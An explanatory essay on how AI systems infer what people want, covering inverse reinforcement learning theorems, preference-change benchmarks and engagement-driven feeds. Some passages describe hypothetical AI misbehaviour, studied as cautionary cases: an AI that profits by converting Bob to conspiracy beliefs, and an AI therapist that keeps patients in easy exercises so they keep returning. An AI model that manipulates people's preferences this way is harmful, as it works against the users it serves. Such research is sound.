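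Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem by itself, because in the theorem's terms an answer is one more action. Someone who always chooses what they least want might also say the opposite of what they mean. Language helps once we assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is much safer than most claims about how people make mistakes, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. In another experiment, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

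Language models are another source of assumptions, because the text they learn from is full of people's explanations of one another's behaviour. A model that reads about Tom will probably suggest that he wants exercise or dislikes waiting, rather than that he secretly wants to take the lift. Its starting probabilities come from human judgements instead of program length, so the result about simplicity doesn't apply. A developer who relies on them assumes that these judgements are sound and that they fit this particular person. Either assumption may be wrong. For example, psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

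### Would unlimited data and computing power help?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) sets aside every practical difficulty by imagining a computer with unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a simple person in a toy world.

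According to this argument, an assistant that only has to do a task as well as an expert can copy the expert, so a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour is always better. But a perfect model would also reproduce the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the assistant has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Only a model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought", can provide that knowledge.

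Developers can't train such a model by rewarding accurate predictions, because the table already predicts everything. Human behaviour comes from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce, not from rational choices with some random noise added. Christiano suspects that if someone worked out what the brain is really optimising, the answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone asking the question wants to know. He expects describing human imperfections to be about as hard as describing human behaviour in full.

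This argument isn't a proof, and Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains. Someone driving to a destination has a clear aim and usually achieves it, so a simple model of error is accurate enough. Researchers call this narrow value learning, which infers modest goals within one kind of task. Ambitious value learning seeks to describe what someone wants well enough that a system could use the description to act far better than any human. Narrow learning avoids Christiano's problem by assuming that people are already competent at the task, which was reasonable for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers. Christiano thinks it probably won't work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond any one domain. AI systems have solved some mathematical problems that human experts had left open, but in mathematics a proof checker, rather than human behaviour,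 can supply the goal.

In one afternoon, a personal assistant may help someone with a narrow task, such as booking a train, and a broad one, such as deciding whether to change careers. Many of the things people want from an assistant fall somewhere between the two.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this mathematically in several papers. The first, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compares the standard assumptions about how people choose.

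Unlike the assumption that people always choose perfectly, the Boltzmann assumption allows for many kinds of mistakes. If the person has some chance of taking any action but takes the best ones most often, the inferred reward will have the right best policy, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Someone who opens a video app most evenings when they would rather study doesn't meet this condition. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the mistakes follow the formula, although the observer can still be wrong about β. With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, a wrong β only makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small. With two candidate goals of fixed size, as in the Spanish example, a wrong β can still lead the observer to favour the wrong goal.

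None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting error can be. Their scale runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards score close to 0.5. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward about 0.5 or more away from the true one.

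In the gym example, raising the potential inside the gym from 30 to 300 makes Nadia's shaped rewards 269 for going in and −297 for leaving. A visit is still worth 1.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.91 it is worth −1.27, whereas under the original reward it is worth 1.73. The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the potential must be to reverse the advice, but a large enough potential always exists. Researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

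Errors about the environment can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate imagine someone walking on a grid where the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, an attempt to step right moves the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any rightward move, while another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. On slippery ground, the second reward also averages (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 point per attempt to step right. If leftward moves earn the exact opposite under each reward, both rewards lead to identical behaviour on slippery ground. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, a person would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

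Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. Suppose someone likes tea 0.001 points more than coffee. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, they would choose tea 50.025% of the time, compared with 49.975% if they preferred coffee by the same amount. An observer would need millions of choices to tell which they prefer. Confusing the two preferences would matter little here, but Skalse and Abate proved that the problem remains even if every candidate reward has the same substantial overall size.

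These are worst-case results, so a single misleading pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people are likely to have a reward that gives them 269 points for entering a gym and takes away 297 for leaving. A developer can exclude such rewards in advance, for example by assuming that only one move in the task earns any points. The discount factor then no longer affects which policy is best, so Skalse and Abate's result about it no longer applies. But the developer has to be sure that the true reward is among those that remain, and a person who cares about more than one thing doesn't fit the one-move assumption.

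### Learning people's biases from data

A system could try to learn which mistakes people make instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose true rewards they knew. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid being tempted, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each type also had a version that chose somewhat randomly, making twelve types in all.

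A neural network learned how each type planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to find the rewards. Every test used 8,000 demonstrations. In one method, the researchers gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of them, and it inferred the rest. In another, they gave it none of the true rewards but started with a network trained to plan almost perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred rewards.

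| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning the biases clearly worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But both successful methods needed the kind of help that is necessary under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. One was given people's goals in most of the tasks, and the other assumed that people were nearly rational. Both also relied on each simulated person planning the same way in every task, whereas real people may be careful with money but not with sleep.

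The last row of the table supports Christiano's point about accuracy. The researchers moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the perfect planner's next move. The system that started from nothing had inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the system that started from near-perfect planning.

The neural network also introduced its own errors. For the simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact program averaged only 71.9% over all twelve types. It failed almost completely on two of the types that chose somewhat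 randomly. The researchers recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. More capable networks might reduce the planning errors, but researchers would still need to assume something about what people want.

### Mistaking means for ends

Even someone who makes no mistakes can mislead a system about what they value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

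The usual way of learning from comparisons tends to confuse the two. As in the backflip experiment, it assumes that people choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each. But people also consider where a clip is leading. Someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure will prefer a clip in which it moves closer, even if it doesn't arrive. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people always compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link every state, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant. The system then treats progress towards something good as good in itself.

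A small confusion can produce the worst possible result, even though this may sound harmless because it encourages progress. The researchers give an example with three states, which could describe a novelist. The novelist waits an average of 98 days for an idea, spends one miserable day editing, which is worth −1, and then enjoys publication day, which is worth 20. That averages 0.19 points a day over 100 days. If an assistant learns the right rewards except that it gives editing 1 point instead of −1, it will value the full cycle at 21 points per 100 days, or 0.21 a day, and editing the same book forever at 1 point a day. It will therefore keep the novelist editing, which has a true value of −1 a day, the lowest average possible.

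Potential-based shaping also rewards intermediate steps, but it takes the points back later. Nadia gets 26 points for entering the gym and loses 27 when she leaves. The novelist's assistant gives points for editing and never takes them back, so it has no reason to move on.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that it rewarded climbing as an end in itself rather than as a step towards the key.

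The problem is severe when a person can rarely reach the real goal but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it. Many long-term goals fit this description, since people usually get a degree once but can revise for exams indefinitely. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist treating patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion briefly, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value each short success might repeat the easy exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. The researchers have proved their result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work.

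One possible solution is to change the assumption about how people choose. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes a model that scores each clip as

total reward within the clip + expected future value of where it ends

The system learns both parts from people's choices, then uses only the reward as its goal. It can prefer a clip in which the robot approaches the treasure without treating the approach as valuable in itself. This removes the mismatch behind the proof about single-step comparisons, but it assumes instead that people's choices reflect a consistent view of what will happen next. That view may be mistaken or may change with experience.

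## What if the person is still learning, or changes over time?

Most methods for inferring a goal treat it as fixed and assume that the person already knows how to pursue it. Over several weeks, either assumption can be wrong. Someone may still be finding out what they like or learning how to get it. They may also give in to temptation or come to want something else.

The same record can fit all four explanations. Maya watches one film every Friday. In the first four weeks she picks a documentary, a comedy, another documentary and a thriller, and in the next four she picks only thrillers.

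| Explanation | What happened | What a film service should do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what she likes | She tried three genres and enjoyed thrillers most | Suggest thrillers, and perhaps a genre she hasn't tried |
| Learning how to get it | She always wanted thrillers but chose by the poster, and three films turned out to be something else | Suggest thrillers and ignore the early choices |
| Temptation | She wants to watch documentaries, but thrillers fill the home screen and her resolve gave out | Put a documentary where she will see it first |
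| A change in what she wants | She liked documentaries until a new job left her wanting to switch off | Suggest thrillers for now and watch for another change |

All four explanations predict that Maya will choose another thriller next Friday. They differ over her choices in the early weeks, which could have been experiments, mistakes, her better judgement, or an accurate reflection of tastes that have since changed.

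### Inferring the goal of someone who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer about a person who is still learning. In each round, the person chooses an option and finds out how rewarding it is. The observer sees only the choice and has to guess the reward function.

One way to describe such a person is by their regret, meaning the reward they have missed by not choosing the best option every time:

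regret = T × R(best option) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)]

T is the number of rounds, R is the true reward function, scaled from 0 to 1, and a₁ to a_T are the person's choices. The person is a no-regret learner if their regret never exceeds some f(T) for which f(T)/T shrinks towards zero as T grows. They may never stop making mistakes, but their average regret per round approaches zero.

Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to Maya, a documentary 0.6 and a comedy 0.2. Her eight films are worth 6.4 out of a possible 8, so her total regret is 1.6, or 0.2 per film. If she watches only thrillers from then on, her total regret stays at 1.6, and after 80 films the average is 0.02 per film.

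A film service can do almost as well as Maya by suggesting whatever she watched last time. Its first suggestion loses at most 1 point. After that, each suggestion loses as much as her choice the week before, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If it opens with a comedy, it loses 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.4 points over the eight weeks, compared with Maya's 1.6. If the best choice depends on the situation, such as whether children are watching, the service can suggest what she last chose in that situation. The bound then becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

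This guarantee relies on Maya's choices improving. If she is giving in to temptation, copying her will repeat the lapses.

Copying also doesn't reveal how much she likes the other options, and no method can guarantee to find out. Someone who watches a thriller every week has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other two genres are worth 0. They also have no regret if all three genres are worth 1/3, because then no choice is a mistake. Any guess at the value of thrillers is off by at least 1/3 in one of these cases. The choices are the same in both, so the observer never learns which is true, and in the worse case the errors add up to at least T/3 over T weeks. This matters when the service runs out of thrillers, because the person's choices don't show whether a documentary would be an acceptable substitute.

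The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes. In the other model of the learner, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of each option's value. These estimates improve, so their total error grows more slowly than T. Even someone who ends up knowing exactly what they like will still make mistakes, mostly small ones, so how often they choose each option shows how much they like it:

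value of an option = ln(share of choices) / β + a constant

If Maya's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% documentaries and 10% comedies, and β is 1, a thriller is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than a documentary, and a documentary is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than a comedy. Her early experiments distort the shares, but they matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster. A record a hundred times as long then cuts the average error almost tenfold. The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option, and it weakens if they rarely choose one of them.

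The paper leaves open whether an observer can predict this learner's choice probabilities equally well. It conjectures that some method achieves a total error of about β√(nT) for *n* options, with a similar bound when choices depend on the situation, and proves that such a result would also limit the loss from acting on the inferred reward. The theorem about values already limits this loss somewhat, since an observer whose values are off by at most *e* can't pick an option more than 2*e* below the best. But the conjectured bound would hold even for options the person almost never picks.

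All these results concern idealised learners whose true reward function never changes and who get the same pleasure from an option every time.

### Helping a learner

An observer has to wait for the person to try things, but an assistant can speed up the search. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person with several options of unknown value, such as ways to arrange a desk. The person asks for one arrangement, and a robot sets up either that one or another. The person then finds out how good it is, but the robot never does.

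If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally slips, the robot can provide whatever they have requested most often and, on average, make only a limited number of mistakes. If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. For example, they might first try the best arrangement on a day when they have a headache and go back to the old one. The robot then keeps supplying the old one, and the better one is never tried again. Chan and colleagues proved that the robot can avoid this by bringing back every arrangement from time to time, but less and less often, as long as the person asks most often for whatever has worked best so far.

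The researchers also simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option had its own unknown chance of giving 1 point. The researchers trained a neural network to help each kind of person, then measured how much its help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Change if the robot has the right model | Change if it assumes they already know what they like |
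|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has worked best, sometimes picks at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are still unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A person who switches options after every failure learns badly alone, because one unlucky round makes them abandon a good option. But they can be easier to help than someone who chooses well, because the robot can tell from their next request whether the last round succeeded. With help, this kind of learner finished only 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help.

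In another version, the robot could act or let the person act. It learned to show the person every option, watch what they chose, and then stick with their apparent favourite. A robot trained on the assumption that people already know what they like didn't show them the options first. For Maya, this suggests offering a few films from each genre before drawing conclusions, though the people in these experiments were simulated.

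### Temptation and mistaken beliefs

More experience won't help if Maya already knows that she prefers documentaries and watches thrillers anyway. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include such lapses in their model of the person. They divide the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. This hyperbolic discounting can reverse a choice when a temptation gets close.

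Their example is a hungry walker whose route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. Say the café is worth 10, a donut is worth 6 and *k* is 1. At the start, the café is five steps away and the donut shop is three. The café feels worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the donut 6/4 = 1.5, so the walker sets off for the café. Two steps later, the café feels worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the donut 6/2 = 3, so the walker goes in for a donut. A walker who foresees this will take a longer route that avoids the shop.

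The algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, impatience, foresight, beliefs and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them. Beliefs matter because someone who takes the long route may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

In one test, the walker ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long way round. Counting visits suggests a preference for donuts, but the algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, 54% may not be a majority, but about half the judges still rejected the answer that counting gives. The test measures only agreement with human judges, because the walker is imaginary and has no true preference to check. When Evans and colleagues gave people no background about the walker, those people mentioned mistaken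 beliefs and ordinary preferences more than temptation in their explanations.

Asking Maya on Tuesday to choose Friday's film would provide better evidence than watching what she picks on Fridays for another month. If she picks documentaries in advance and thrillers on the night, temptation is a more likely explanation than a change of taste.

### When the assistant changes what someone wants

An assistant that shows people new things may change what they like as well as help them discover it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process. This state covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can score well under one θ and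 badly under another, so the designer has to decide which θ to judge it by.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new standards. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, influencing him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third exposure onwards. They also proved a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the switch than they could be before it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing it.

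They compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Definition | Whose reward function scores the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay within one step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in early views and can leave the later person miserable |
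| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do and still rewards clickbait |
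| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

A case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the weakness of using the initial reward most clearly. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates the life once he has it. The AI can still change his later preferences while ignoring them.

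Training a system to look only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation, but the system will also miss delayed harms, such as the loss of trust after a reader clicks on a misleading headline. A system that looked further ahead could account for that loss of trust, but it would also have a reason to influence people slowly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come closest to the real-time definition, and that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final one.

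The last definition in the table is the researchers' own. It permits a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved under any of these reward functions without doing worse under another. A single reward function can therefore rule out a policy, even a reward function the person would come to have only through manipulation. The definition also relies on a clear meaning of "doing nothing", which is hard to specify for an assistant that someone already uses every day.

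Mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable, because Bob's numbers would equally fit someone who dreads a first swimming lesson and grows to love swimming.

### The earlier self or the later one?

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

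One reason to follow her earlier self is that she gave the instruction for exactly this moment, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. But if the assistant always followed a person's earlier self, nobody could change their mind. Her present self has an adult's ordinary claim to decide what she eats, but is also the one affected by temptation. Her later self will know how things turned out, but if the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, she may be content only because of what it told her. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have raised a similar problem for policies that steer people towards choices they will later approve of, because the policy may itself produce the approval.

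Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, argues for combining the values of past, present and future selves, as a group might combine its members' views. This still requires somebody to decide how much each self counts. Others look at how the change came about, and would give the woman's new wish more weight if she changed her mind after seeing her doctor than if the assistant persuaded her.

This last approach seems the most useful for an assistant, which can at least record its own part in the change. The approach still needs a standard for acceptable influence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

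### How well do assistants notice a change?

An assistant has to notice a change before it can decide how to respond. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users who had histories of up to 60 conversations. The best models at the time chose the right reply from four options in about 52% of cases. The 15 models tested averaged 72% on questions about the reason for a past change, but only 43% when recommending something to suit the user's current preferences.

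The change can be harder to spot when nobody states it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2% overall, but its score depended heavily on the question.

| Type of question | Both remarks concern the same fact | One change has a knock-on effect |
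|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that the change affects | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually say that the user no longer cycled, but it often wrote a bicycle maintenance plan when the request was worded as if the user still cycled daily. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. It raised the score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that were about the old fact or assumed it was still true. On ordinary requests, the system scored only 32% and 43%.

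*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice but never says so. Models had to choose the reply that suited the user's current preference from five options, one of which often matched an old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

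When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. They also did slightly worse on changed preferences, scoring 25.1% on those and 27.9% on unchanged ones. Both effects are small, so most of the difficulty in this test doesn't come from preferences changing.

A smaller test with newer models isolates the problem better. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and 27.0% with only the relevant conversations. Gemini 4 scored 63.5% and 58.0%. Removing months of irrelevant chat didn't help. But when Li and colleagues added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference, the scores rose to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4. The models had the evidence they needed but often failed to draw the intended conclusion from it.

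That conclusion isn't always obvious to people either, since many new chief executives may still enjoy Socratic discussion. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, all three human annotators chose the intended new preference on 70% of 60 sampled questions.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often events change preferences. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Counting changes of at least two points raised this to 46%. Some of these changes may come from people answering surveys inconsistently. The main estimate excludes cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings change without the experience.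 Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

Even so, by the stricter measure, an assistant that expected no large change would have been right after more than 80% of events. But 59% of the questions in *HorizonBench* concern preferences that have changed. Training an assistant only to do well on such questions might teach it to expect a large change after every promotion or house move.

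Tests therefore need to penalise false alarms as well as missed changes. *CAPTURE* (2026) does this with 40 people who used an assistant over two to three weeks. After each session, they judged whether each preference the assistant had inferred was genuine, temporary, specific to one context or incorrect. The method also counts only users' own contributions as evidence of their preferences, so an assistant can't confirm its guess about someone by repeating it to them.

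## What happens when a system is optimised for clicks and approval?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, have learned from everyday behaviour for longer than any chatbot. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as whether a user would reply, repost or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. Platforms call these reactions engagement and usually treat them as a sign that people want what they see. That is often true, but engagement can also rise while people get less out of the platform. Chatbots that learn from their users' approval can go wrong in a similar way.

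### Longer sessions, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. If the guest had been eating salad, the host could safely refill the bowl.

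Their mathematical model gives each user a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, it gets an average value of *v* from each item, but it gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it remains interested with probability *q*. The impulsive side looks only at the current item. With probability *p*, the item makes the user go straight on to the next one, even if the reflective side has had enough. This gives

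average session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items that follow, which bring no value and still cost *W* each. If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the results are:

| Chance that impulse carries the user on (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
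|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0, because the user stops visiting |

If a platform made its content steadily harder to put down, sessions would double in length, and then the user would quit without warning. Better content can also lengthen sessions. With *p* at 0, raising *q* to 2/3 also produces an average of three items per session, but the benefit is 3. The platform therefore can't tell from session length alone whether a three-item session is worth 3 to the user or only 1.

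Gripping content is often more enjoyable as well. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 2*p*. The benefit then grows from 2 to a peak of 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and sessions lengthen from two items to three. As *p* rises further, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.84 and the average session lasts 7.4 items. A platform that maximised session length would therefore raise *p* beyond the value that gives the greatest benefit.

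The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the harm doesn't depend on advertising or greed. However, the model is theoretical rather than based on measurements. It also assumes that only the reflective side's preferences count. Click data couldn't confirm that judgement, and it is sometimes wrong, such as when an evening of silly videos is the rest someone needs.

### The inversion problem

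In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) find the same difficulty well beyond social media. An inversion problem arises when a developer cares about a mental state, such as what someone prefers or knows, but has data only on behaviour. The developer must then work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state.

The researchers compare interpreting clicks to using sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but they can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. The researchers argue that we similarly need psychology to infer preferences from clicks, even though a click looks like a preference in itself.

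They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has been keeping only a few small bags in the house. The Doritos always get eaten, so the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. It very accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they would like. More data would improve the predictions without revealing the owner's regret, which illustrates Christiano's point about perfect models of behaviour.

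Expert judgement raises the same problem. Programs that read X-rays are usually trained on radiologists' diagnoses, but radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts what a radiologist would say will learn from the diagnoses they made when tired as well as those they made when fresh. A hospital could partly address this by recording how long each radiologist had been working, which it could do easily, but as far as the researchers know, developers typically don't collect that information. A film service could similarly record whether a viewer searched for a film or let it start automatically.

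### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied the gap between Twitter users' engagement and their stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

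The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' rating | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
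| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, however, they liked its tweets only very slightly more overall and liked its political tweets less. The comparison feed showed tweets from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so those choices can't explain the extra anger.

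The researchers then simulated a third feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship and more happiness than the engagement feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility fell because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

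Nobody used the third feed, and half of the tweets available for it came from the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The experiment also captured each feed at a single moment. Separate research on Facebook and Instagram found that changes to ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

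*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much depends on which behaviour a platform learns from. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They asked users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. They then measured how well the two matched on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended to go against their values (−0.15).

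Likes and reposts correlated with users' values (0.22 to 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party). Replies barely did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), probably because people often reply to argue. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who often replies to argue may therefore see more and more posts they object to. The data on people's own reactions came from only 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

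### Inferring dissatisfaction after a click

*MTRec* (2025) describes an attempt to detect disappointment without asking anyone. Someone who clicks on an attractive headline and dislikes the article will probably avoid similar headlines afterwards. The researchers therefore apply inverse reinforcement learning to a user's whole sequence of clicks and skips. They infer the satisfaction from each action as

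satisfaction = long-term value of the action − γ × long-term value of the situation that follows

where γ is the discount factor. The method estimates a range of possible satisfaction for each action, because the same video may please someone one day and annoy them the next. The recommender then trains on two goals at once. It still learns to predict clicks, but it also earns credit for recommending items that the first model expects to satisfy.

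In a simulated online shop, adding the inferred satisfaction raised the average click rate from 54% to 68% with one learning algorithm and from 71% to 91% with another. But the satisfaction model had learned from 100,000 simulated sessions selected for click rates above 50%, so some of the gain may come from imitating sessions with many clicks. In a week-long test with real users of a short-video platform that has tens of millions of visitors a day, average viewing time rose by about 7%.

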